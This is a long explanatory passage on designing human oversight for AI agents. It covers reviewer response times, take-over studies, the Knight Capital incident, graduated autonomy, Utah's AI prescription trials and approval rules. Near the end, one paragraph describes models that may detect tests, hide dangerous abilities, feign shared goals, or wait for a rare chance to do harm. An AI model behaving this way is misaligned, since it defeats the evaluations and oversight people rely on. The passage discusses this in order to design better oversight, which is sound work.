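If recent errors suggest that more will follow, closer oversight could start after an error and end once the agent has worked for a while without one. Yan and colleagues modeled this decision mathematically. In their model, either the AI works alone or a human directs the work with AI help. Using the human costs more, but the human can check the AI's work, which reduces the chance that one error leads to another. The supervisor decides how carefully to check and how urgently to switch between the two arrangements, and each switch has a cost.

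Yan and colleagues then trained a program to make these decisions in a simulation. They gave it the quality of the work and the record of past errors, but not the true risk. Its score combined the value of the work with penalties for using people, switching and instability, so less negative scores are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI | Starting with the human |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
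| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Switching, without a memory of when errors happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switching, with that memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching control between the human and the agent with a memory did better than leaving either in charge throughout. Without the memory, switching did worse than keeping the human in charge from the start. Two other training methods did not improve with the same memory, so the benefit also depended on the training method.

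The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started, the human was in charge 46% of the time in the standard setting. That share fell to 0.9% if each error added half as much extra risk, and rose to 74% if each added one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of the standard figure cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. A company that copied a fixed rule, such as "take over for an hour after any error", could therefore have far too much oversight or far too little.

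These results depend on the simulation being accurate, and nobody has tested the policy with real people supervising real agents. The simulation assumes that checking weakens the link between errors, but a tired reviewer's checks might not. It also assumes that checking affects how often errors happen but not how much harm each one does. The model determines how urgently to switch but not exactly when, so the takeover may come late. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside their model, and that restricted permissions should remain the first line of defence.

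In a simple version for the refund agent, the shop would hold the next 20 refunds for approval whenever a clerk finds a wrong one, and would also check the refunds just before it. The shop could then compare the error rate in those 20 with the usual rate and adjust how many refunds it holds. But this works only if someone finds errors quickly, which the simulation also assumes. If the shop discovers an overpayment only at the end of the month, any errors that followed it will already have gone through.

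## Comparing the time available with the time a human needs

A person watching an agent can prevent harm only if she has at least as much time as she needs, however careful she is. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble she could see to the point of no return, the last moment when stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. The time needed is how long she takes to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act.

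Suppose the shop's agent starts deleting customer records by mistake. The clerk who monitors it takes 60 seconds to notice the alert, 40 to work out what the agent is deleting, 20 to decide that this is wrong and 10 to press stop. She needs 130 seconds, but the agent finishes deleting the records in 20. Even if she noticed the alert instantly, she would still need 70 seconds, so live monitoring cannot prevent this error.

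Now suppose the software holds every deletion for five minutes and alerts the clerk when the hold begins. She has 300 seconds and needs 130, which leaves a margin of 170. (All these figures are invented.)

The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody responds before the hold ends. If the deletion goes ahead, silence counts as consent, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the software cancels the deletion, a human must in effect approve it before the deadline. Cancelling is safer for old records, because a late deletion rarely hurts anyone.

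When harm builds up gradually, even a late stop is useful. If the agent that deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds worked at a steady pace, stopping it after 50 seconds would have saved about half of them.

### How workload reduces the margin

The clerk needs 130 seconds only if she is free when the alert arrives. If she receives 40 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review, she has 80 minutes of work per hour. She can finish 30 requests, so the other ten go unreviewed or join a queue. If they queue, a request that arrives after nine minutes waits about three minutes, and its review uses up the rest of a five-minute hold. After three hours, the wait is an hour. She may well keep up by approving some requests with little or no review, in which case the records would show 40 approvals an hour and no backlog.

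Delays occur even when the clerk has enough time overall, because requests sometimes arrive close together. If they arrive at random and each review takes S minutes, the average wait before a review begins is

W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of her time that reviews take up. For two-minute reviews, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Share of her time | Average wait | Average wait plus review |
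|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |

At 24 requests an hour, the clerk has 12 minutes to spare, but the average request still takes longer than a five-minute hold. Some would miss the deadline even at 15 an hour. The shop can send her fewer requests, add a second reviewer, or put requests with short deadlines first in the queue.

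IMDA recommends monitoring reviewers' response times to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. The shop can also use these records to estimate how much time a clerk needs. It should measure from when the software raises the alert, not from when the clerk opens it, so that the figures include the wait. It should also compare response times at the start and end of a shift, since attention fades.

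### How nuclear regulators compare the two times

Nuclear safety analysts have long had to judge whether a person could respond in time. One of their methods, SPAR-H, estimates how likely a plant operator is to make an error by adjusting a basic error rate for eight factors, including the available time. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that this factor compares the time available with the time required. Ten minutes may therefore be plenty for one task and far too little for another.

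They describe five levels using the time margin, which is the difference between the two times. The last column applies them to the clerk.

| Level | Time margin | Time available if she needs 130 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Negative | 20 seconds |
| Barely adequate | Zero | 130 seconds |
| Nominal | Small | 150 seconds |
| Extra | Larger, but less than the time needed | 220 seconds |
| Expansive | More than the time needed | 300 seconds |

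The original SPAR-H definitions are stricter about diagnosis, which covers all the thinking before an action. Time for diagnosis counts as "extra" only if it also exceeds 30 minutes, so the clerk's five-minute hold would rate as nominal at best. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to rely on overly precise estimates near the boundaries between levels.

Their guidance helps analysts work out what to include in the time needed. An analyst first sets aside enough time for the action itself, then sees how much is left for diagnosis, which includes gathering information and getting permission. If the clerk has to phone a manager before she can stop the agent, the call counts as part of diagnosis, and the shop could save that time by letting her stop the agent on her own authority. Analysts should also avoid counting one problem twice. If a confusing request takes longer to review, they should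 decide whether the confusion or the lack of time is the main obstacle, and penalise both only if each is a separate problem.

SPAR-H's error rates are harder to reuse because, according to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the method's main documents did not clearly explain where its adjustments came from.

A newer method from NRC, called IDHEAS-ECA, takes into account that both times vary. It estimates Pₜ, the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available, and P꜀, the probability that the person fails for another reason, such as misunderstanding the situation. The overall probability of failure is

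1 − (1 − P꜀)(1 − Pₜ).

Suppose the clerk's response time follows a bell curve with an average of 130 seconds and a standard deviation of 60. A hold of 150 seconds is longer than her average, but she would still be late 37% of the time. With a 300-second hold, she would be late about 0.2% of the time. If she also misjudges 10% of the cases she reaches in time, the overall failure rate is 43% with the shorter hold and 10% with the longer one. Extending the hold beyond 300 seconds would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures are errors of judgement.

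As a general rule, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes (*Early initiation of safety systems*, a 2024 guide for its inspectors). Designers should not rely on operators to act during that time, because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once.

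The 30 minutes are a design rule that pushes companies to build safety systems large enough to work unaided, not a measurement of how long operators need. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operator receives a signal, while the association of Western European regulators counts them from the event itself. If the signal comes late, the second method leaves the operator with less than 30 minutes.

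During this period, operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. The shop could likewise let any clerk pause the agent at once but require a second person to lift an automatic pause.

ONR accepts that 30 minutes can be too cautious for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already in control of the crane, can recognise the few possible faults, and always has the same safe response, to stop. Pausing refunds is similar, because a pause of a few minutes is nearly always safe. But if the clerk has to decide which of 500 refunds to reverse, she needs time to diagnose the problem.

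### How long drivers take to resume control

Experiments with automated cars directly measure how long a human needs to take over. The car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

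Several conditions made a large difference:

- Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer if they were holding a device.
- They were 1.41 seconds faster when the warning included a sound than when it was only visual, although few studies compared the two.
- They were a second faster the second time they had to take over.
- They took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available.

A clerk who is busy with other work will probably also respond more slowly, though an alert sound and some practice may help her. The shop could rehearse by triggering a harmless fake deletion without warning and timing her response. Her response times during a long hold may overstate the minimum she needs, because drivers with time to spare seem to use it, for example to check their mirrors.

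Faster responses may also be worse. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This does not show that haste caused the crashes, because a dangerous situation could lead to both a fast response and a crash. The two reviews also disagree about urgency. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, while Sekadakis and Yannis associated urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times.

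The averages also don't show how long slower people take. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some participants could have taken much longer than the mean and that collisions are outliers. The shop should therefore base the length of a hold on its slower responses, such as the time within which clerks finish 95% of reviews.

The driving figures themselves don't apply to agents. A driver can often see the obstacle ahead, whereas a clerk may have to work out from a log what the agent has done. Also, only five of the 129 studies used real cars.

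### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of software that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but its supervisors had too little time, as people overseeing an AI agent can. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

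A technician had failed to install Knight's new code on one of its eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on that server. The old function no longer registered when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

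Knight's staff had trouble at every stage of responding:

- Noticing: the first of 97 automatic emails about the fault arrived at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- Understanding: senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring tool also fell behind and did not show the account's limits.
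- Deciding: Knight had no procedure that told its technical staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- Acting: staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This switched on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

The time Knight had to respond depended on which warning sign people were watching. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, and if they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic stop could have reacted in that time, but no person could. If someone had read the early emails, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost any money.

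A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would also have helped, because staff could have stopped the fault without first understanding it. The SEC suggested that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's (2013) press release.

### Why urgency cuts both ways

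When an action is urgent, waiting for a human's approval can cause harm, but letting the agent act alone is also riskier because there is less time to stop it if it is wrong. Armed forces face this conflict when they have only seconds to respond to an attack.

One way to decide whether an agent should wait for a human is to compare the cost of waiting with the harm that a review could prevent. Suppose a shop's agent flags a customer's account as taken over by a thief and is about to close it. The agent is right 90% of the time. A thief costs the shop $50 a minute, and wrongly closing an account costs $200. Waiting five minutes for a review would cost 0.9 × 5 × $50 = $225 on average and save at most 0.1 × $200 = $20, so the agent should act at once. If the thief cost only $2 a minute, waiting would cost $9 on average and might be worthwhile.

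But the agent could also freeze the account's payments until a clerk reviews it. If freezing an innocent customer's account costs $5, the average cost per freeze is 0.1 × $5 = $0.50. The freeze stops the thief immediately and gives the clerk time to decide whether to close the account.

The apparent urgency of an action is also worth checking. The deletion in the first example takes 20 seconds, but nothing gets worse if it starts an hour later. A customer who demands a refund within five minutes may be impatient, or may be a fraudster hoping nobody will check.

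### Choosing a control that works in time

If a human cannot respond in time, the shop can change the time available or use a control that does not depend on a quick human response. It has five main options:

| Option | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance, such as $2,000 of refunds a day | Works at any speed and needs no attention at the time | Allows errors below the limit and blocks some legitimate actions above it |
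| Hold before the action | Gives a reviewer time and costs little if the action can wait | Fails if the reviewer is too busy, and can be costly if the action is urgent |
| Reversible first step, such as freezing an account | Lets the agent act at once and a human decide later | Many actions have no such step, and a freeze does more harm the longer it lasts |
| Automatic stop | Reacts faster than any person | Needs a clear sign of danger and a safe way to stop |
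| Refusal to delegate | Removes the risk of an error by the agent | Loses the agent's speed, and a human may also make mistakes |

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighter aircraft shows how an automatic stop can leave a human time to act first. A pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn or fail to notice how close the ground is. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It waits until a pilot would normally have pulled up, then rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and returns control. If it acted earlier, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might switch it off.

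The system has to detect one well-defined danger, and its recovery is nearly always safer than continuing. Excessive refunds are similar because software can add up the payments and pause them at a limit. A misleading promise to a customer is harder to detect because no simple measurement reveals it. A stop can also leave a task half finished, so the shop should decide in advance what state the agent must leave things in.

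The options can be combined. To stop the account thief, the shop could let the agent freeze up to 20 accounts an hour, pause it automatically if it tries to freeze more, and have a clerk review each freeze within 30 minutes. Without the limit, a faulty agent might freeze every customer's account before anyone looked.

When a nuclear company cannot show that operators would respond reliably, ONR expects it to change the plant's design or operation so that safety no longer depends on their response. The equivalent for an agent may be to reserve the action for a person. This is easiest to justify when the action can wait. If it can't, the shop has to compare the harm from a person's late response with the harm the agent might do within strict limits.

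## Deciding when a track record justifies less oversight

Suppose the shop's clerks have approved the refund agent's proposals for a month and found almost nothing wrong. They will want to stop checking every refund, and at some point they should, because they could spend the time on riskier work. How much they can reduce their checking depends on what a month of good results proves.

### Trust and trustworthiness

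Trust is a person's attitude towards an agent, while trustworthiness is how well the agent does the job. Either can change without the other. Tidier summaries may lead a clerk to trust the agent more without making its refunds more accurate, and a faulty update may make the agent worse long before anyone trusts it less.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A clerk who trusts the refund agent too much relies on it where it fails, and one who trusts it too little does work by hand that the agent would have done well.

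They also describe two ways in which trust can be too coarse. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in the automation's ability barely change it, as when a clerk trusts an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong as much as one that gets 1% wrong. It has poor specificity if it is the same for every part of the system and at all times. A clerk with more specific trust might rely on the agent for card refunds but not for gift cards, and rely on it less in the week after an update.

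### How trust can grow without good evidence

An error that nobody notices counts as a success. Suppose the agent gets 40 of 1,000 refunds wrong, half of them too small and half too large. If the shop learns of errors only from complaints, it hears about the 20 refunds that were too small and concludes that the error rate is 2% when it is really 4%. It may then adjust the agent to reduce complaints, which could make the agent give larger refunds, stopping the complaints but increasing the overpayments.

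Trust can also reinforce itself, because people who trust an agent more check it less and so find fewer errors. If a clerk reviews all 1,000 refunds and notices 80% of the errors, she records 32. If she is satisfied with that and reviews only a random 100 the next month, she will record about three. The agent now seems ten times better, although it hasn't changed. The shop can avoid this mistake by dividing the errors recorded by the number of refunds checked, which gives about 3% in both months. It also needs to know how many errors the clerk misses.

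### How users extend trust to a coding agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how people relax oversight when they have no formal rule. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

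Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of her attention.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the study does not show how many of those turns contained errors. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, so many users may have stopped reading the prompts before they turned them off.

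Some of the increase may have causes other than trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been setting up the product the way they preferred. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. To find out whether experienced users supervise better, researchers would have to compare how many errors they miss with how many beginners miss.

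People don't seem to adjust their oversight to the difficulty of the task. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One explanation is that complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

Anthropic suggests that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours as evidence. But an agent that fails half of the tasks of that length still needs someone to check its results, so the figure is weak evidence for less oversight where errors are serious.

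### Relaxing oversight in steps

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation relaxes oversight in steps as evidence accumulates, and tightens it again after failures or changes. For the refund agent, the procedure might be:

1. State the task and conditions: card refunds under $100, requested in English or French, under the March policy, with the current model and four named tools.
2. Run the agent under full review. A clerk approves every refund and records each error and its size.
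3. Before the review starts, set the evidence required, such as no errors in the first 300 refunds.
4. Relax one step. The agent pays at once, and a clerk checks every refund later the same day.
5. After another 700 refunds without an error, relax again and audit a random 5%.
6. Keep the audit going, and write down what would reverse each step.

The shop should choose the number in advance because even a poor agent will eventually have a good streak. An agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong has only an 8% chance of getting the first 50 right. But if the shop keeps watching until it sees 50 correct refunds in a row, that will take about 240 refunds on average. The shop should also decide beforehand what it will do if the test turns up an error, or it may find a reason to excuse the error.

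Step 4 removes the delay for customers and shows how the agent performs when nobody corrects it before the money moves. It saves no reviewing time, since the clerk still checks everything. It suits actions the shop can still put right a few hours later, so it would be a poor choice for emails to the mailing list.

The audit in step 5 is meant to detect changes. If the agent handles 1,000 such refunds a day, an auditor checks 50. If an unnoticed change raises the error rate to 5% and she recognises every error she sees, she has a 92% chance of finding one on the first day. If the rate rises only to 1%, her chance is about 40% on the first day and 97% within a week.

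The rules for reversing a step could look like this:

| What happens | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The auditor finds a small error | Checks similar refunds, and returns to full review if there is another within a month |
| The agent makes a serious error, such as sending out someone's bank details | Pauses the agent, finds the cause, and restarts with prior approval |
| The shop installs a new model or tool | Requires prior approval again until the agent passes the old test cases and a new sample |
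| The refund policy changes | Requires prior approval for the refunds it affects |
| Nobody has done the audit for two weeks | Returns to full review, because the evidence is out of date |

After an update, the shop may be able to use a shorter test than the first, since only some of the agent's work will be new. Any clerk should be able to move the agent back a step, since doing so by mistake only adds some hours of review. Only the person responsible for the standard should be able to move it forward, because a mistake there lets errors through.

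Oversight can also tighten within a single run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

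This rule doesn't depend on a person noticing a problem. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or that the classifier has misunderstood a legitimate job, and the user can find out which. However, an agent whose mistakes look plausible may never trigger a block. A user who takes over may not have been paying attention until then and would need time to catch up. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, however well auto mode has worked for them.

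### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, the US state of Utah began a trial of graduated autonomy in medicine. It temporarily waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity, photograph their prescription label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot change the treatment or renew controlled substances. It passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

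The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a newer trial, which began in September 2026, has similar phases. In that trial, AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

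| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | 100 patients |
| 2. The AI prescribes and doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every renewal | 500 patients, daily reviews |
| 3. Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

The smaller numbers for acne are defensible because the wrong cream will usually do less harm than the wrong heart medicine. Nolla's AI is also limited to treatments approved in advance. But 100 correct prescriptions would only support the claim that its error rate is below 3%.

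Doctronic's agreement defines the task well, with a list of 192 permitted drugs, but is less clear about the evidence required to move to the next phase. It names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026), that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Without a number, the state will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

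How the 250 cases are counted also matters. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 reviews. Counting overall would leave some classes with very few. For example, five of the 192 drugs act against blood clots, so if patients requested every drug equally often, only about seven of the 250 would be renewing one of these. Seven correct renewals in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%.

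### What the first results show

Doctors reviewed every request in the first five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered about 19 of the 28 referrals justified and the other nine overcautious.

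A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, up from 91% with the first doctor alone. But because the second doctor reviewed only the questioned renewals, the figure could not have fallen. Second opinions on a sample of the approved ones might have lowered it.

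*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, gives a more useful comparison by reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Doctors often differ, so it would be unreasonable to expect 100% agreement. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, two doctors reading the same notes could both miss it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

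About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefited patients.

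### The doctors' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment because a patient's condition, side effects and other medicines may have changed. In an interview for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

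The state refused to suspend the trial, replying that the AI's questions cover such changes and that a doctor still approved every renewal. The doctor's approval is a good defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, in which patients may receive the medicine before any doctor has looked at the case. The state can change or cancel the trial at any time, and it has removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list.

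The American College of Physicians (2026) objects to using agreement rates alone as evidence of safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly refuses renewals, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. It also warns that doctors may trust the AI's recommendations too much. If so, agreement could rise during the first phase because reviewers had become less careful, and the state might mistake this for progress.

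Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first phase seven months after launch, although the agreement covers only 12 months. Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare says doctors check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every case. If each of the 1,000 patients had one renewal, doctors would review 100 cases instead of 1,000. If they found no errors, 1,000 reviews would support an error rate below 0.3%, while 100 would support only a rate below 3%.

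### Why a clean record may not be enough

A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if doctors found no serious error among all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases, the true rate could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. An organisation can learn faster from near misses, such as a dangerous renewal that a doctor stopped, because they are more common than injuries. It can also keep prior approval or strict limits for actions that could cause a disaster, regardless of the agent's record on ordinary actions.

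A good record on one task also doesn't necessarily carry over to others. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

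Regulators may approve new uses of AI before there is enough evidence to support them. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's trial low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use soon leads to many others. Utah has since allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, and the state mentions about 40 new proposals in its slides. These trials may be justified, but each needs its own evidence.

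Improving an AI agent can make its track record out of date. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals overcautious. But the doctors' 91% agreement rate applies to the cautious version. The additional renewals would be cases the AI used to refer to a doctor, and they may well be harder. Doctors should therefore approve them in advance for a while, even if other renewals in the trial no longer need it.

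The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), which sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model might hide dangerous abilities or pretend to share its developers' goals. If an agent can tell when a person is reviewing its every action, its record under full review may not predict how it behaves with less oversight.

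The Consensus supports parts of the stepwise approach. It recommends a cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials, for studying how AI affects people's mental health. Its ten principles for managing agents include validation before deployment, but also monitoring during operation, the ability to interrupt the agent, and human oversight, so under these principles an agent that passes a test still needs later controls. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the practices behind the principles are much more mature than others.

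The shop can make a test harder to recognise by choosing which refunds to audit only after the agent has paid them, and by giving the agent the same instructions and tools at every stage. It can compare the error rate in these audits with the rate under full review. A sudden increase after the shop relaxes oversight would be a reason to restore the earlier level, whether the agent had recognised the test or the clerks had been correcting its mistakes without recording them. But an agent that waited for one rare opportunity to do serious harm could pass every audit until then, so the cap on its payment tool should stay in place however good its record is.

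## Combining the criteria into a rule

Two people could agree on how severe, reversible, new and ambiguous a payment is and still disagree about whether an agent may send it, so they need a rule that turns the ratings into a decision. Under a gate rule, any single condition is enough to require human approval. Under a scoring rule, an organisation adds up the ratings or sorts actions into tiers. Under an expected-cost rule, it compares the harm a review would prevent with the cost of the review.

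Suppose the shop now has another agent, which pays suppliers' invoices. Most payments are small, but a few are for $40,000.

### Gates

Under gates, the software holds an action for approval if it meets any condition on a list, however safe it looks in other respects. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the organisation liable.
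- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job.
- Actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount. These come on top of the organisation's own checkpoints.

IMDA also recommends that the software refuse any new action by default if nobody has set an approval policy for it. If the payments agent tries to pay in a cryptocurrency and no rule covers this, the software blocks the payment until someone writes one. Without this default, the agent could take any action that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

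Gates are easy to explain and enforce, and a good rating on one criterion cannot cancel out a bad rating on another. Their main drawback is the number of approvals they require. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include all payments, so the payments agent would need approval for everything it does. Even narrow gates can require many approvals when combined. If five gates each stop 5% of actions independently, together they stop 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. For the shop's 3,000 daily refund requests, that would mean about 680 approvals, or 23 hours of work at two minutes each.

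Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has gates based on the type of action. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or make network requests. Each outside tool has a rule to allow, ask or deny, and a newly connected tool server must pass a trust check. Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests that an internal documentation site may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with access to passwords or live systems needs stricter ones. The same edit can do much more harm in one project than in another, and a gate based only on the type of action would treat both cases the same.

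### Scores and tiers

Adding up scores lets an organisation consider several criteria together, but an action that could do serious harm can still get a low total if it scores low on the other criteria. Suppose the shop scores harm, novelty and ambiguity from 0 to 10 and requires approval when the total reaches 15. A routine $40,000 payment scores 10, 1 and 1, for a total of 12, so it goes through without approval. A summary of last month's invoices in a new format scores 1, 9 and 6, for a total of 16, so it has to wait for approval.

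The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls such methods "compensatory", because good performance on some criteria can make up for poor performance on others. It suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion, eliminating the options that fall short, and then scoring the rest. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, similarly proposes that software that reads invoices and bank statements should work unattended only if the upper bound on each critical kind of error is below a limit chosen in advance. A high average score could otherwise hide errors in amounts or minus signs.

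Lonkar adds that several 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all of them hold. With five kinds of error, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 25%. One remedy is to use a 99% bound for each, which raises the number of clean cases needed from about 3/p to about 4.6/p, where p is the highest acceptable error rate.

The weights in a score can also decide the result. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, UK government guidance from 2024, gives an example in which raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% changes which option comes first. The guidance recommends testing several sets of weights. It also bases each criterion's weight partly on how much the options differ on that criterion, so safety counts for little in choosing between equally safe cars. Similarly, if every action of an agent uses the same customer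 data, the shop cannot use privacy to decide which actions to check first.

Dayos sorted its internal IT requests into tiers using its three questions about severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Severity and reversibility | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it; a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks |
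| 2 | 30% | Moderate, partly reversible | Mapping corrections, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem; an engineer approves the fix |
| 3 | 10% | High, limited reversibility | Security changes, releases to live systems | The agent does not act |

None of the three questions covers how often the agent gets such requests wrong. This may not matter much in tier 1, because the user who asked for help can reject a solution that doesn't work. A bigger concern is that the user may be an impostor. A password reset is easy to reverse if the right employee asked for it, but if an intruder did, they could copy files long before the next audit. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences but gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge whether each type of request is in the right tier.

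### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

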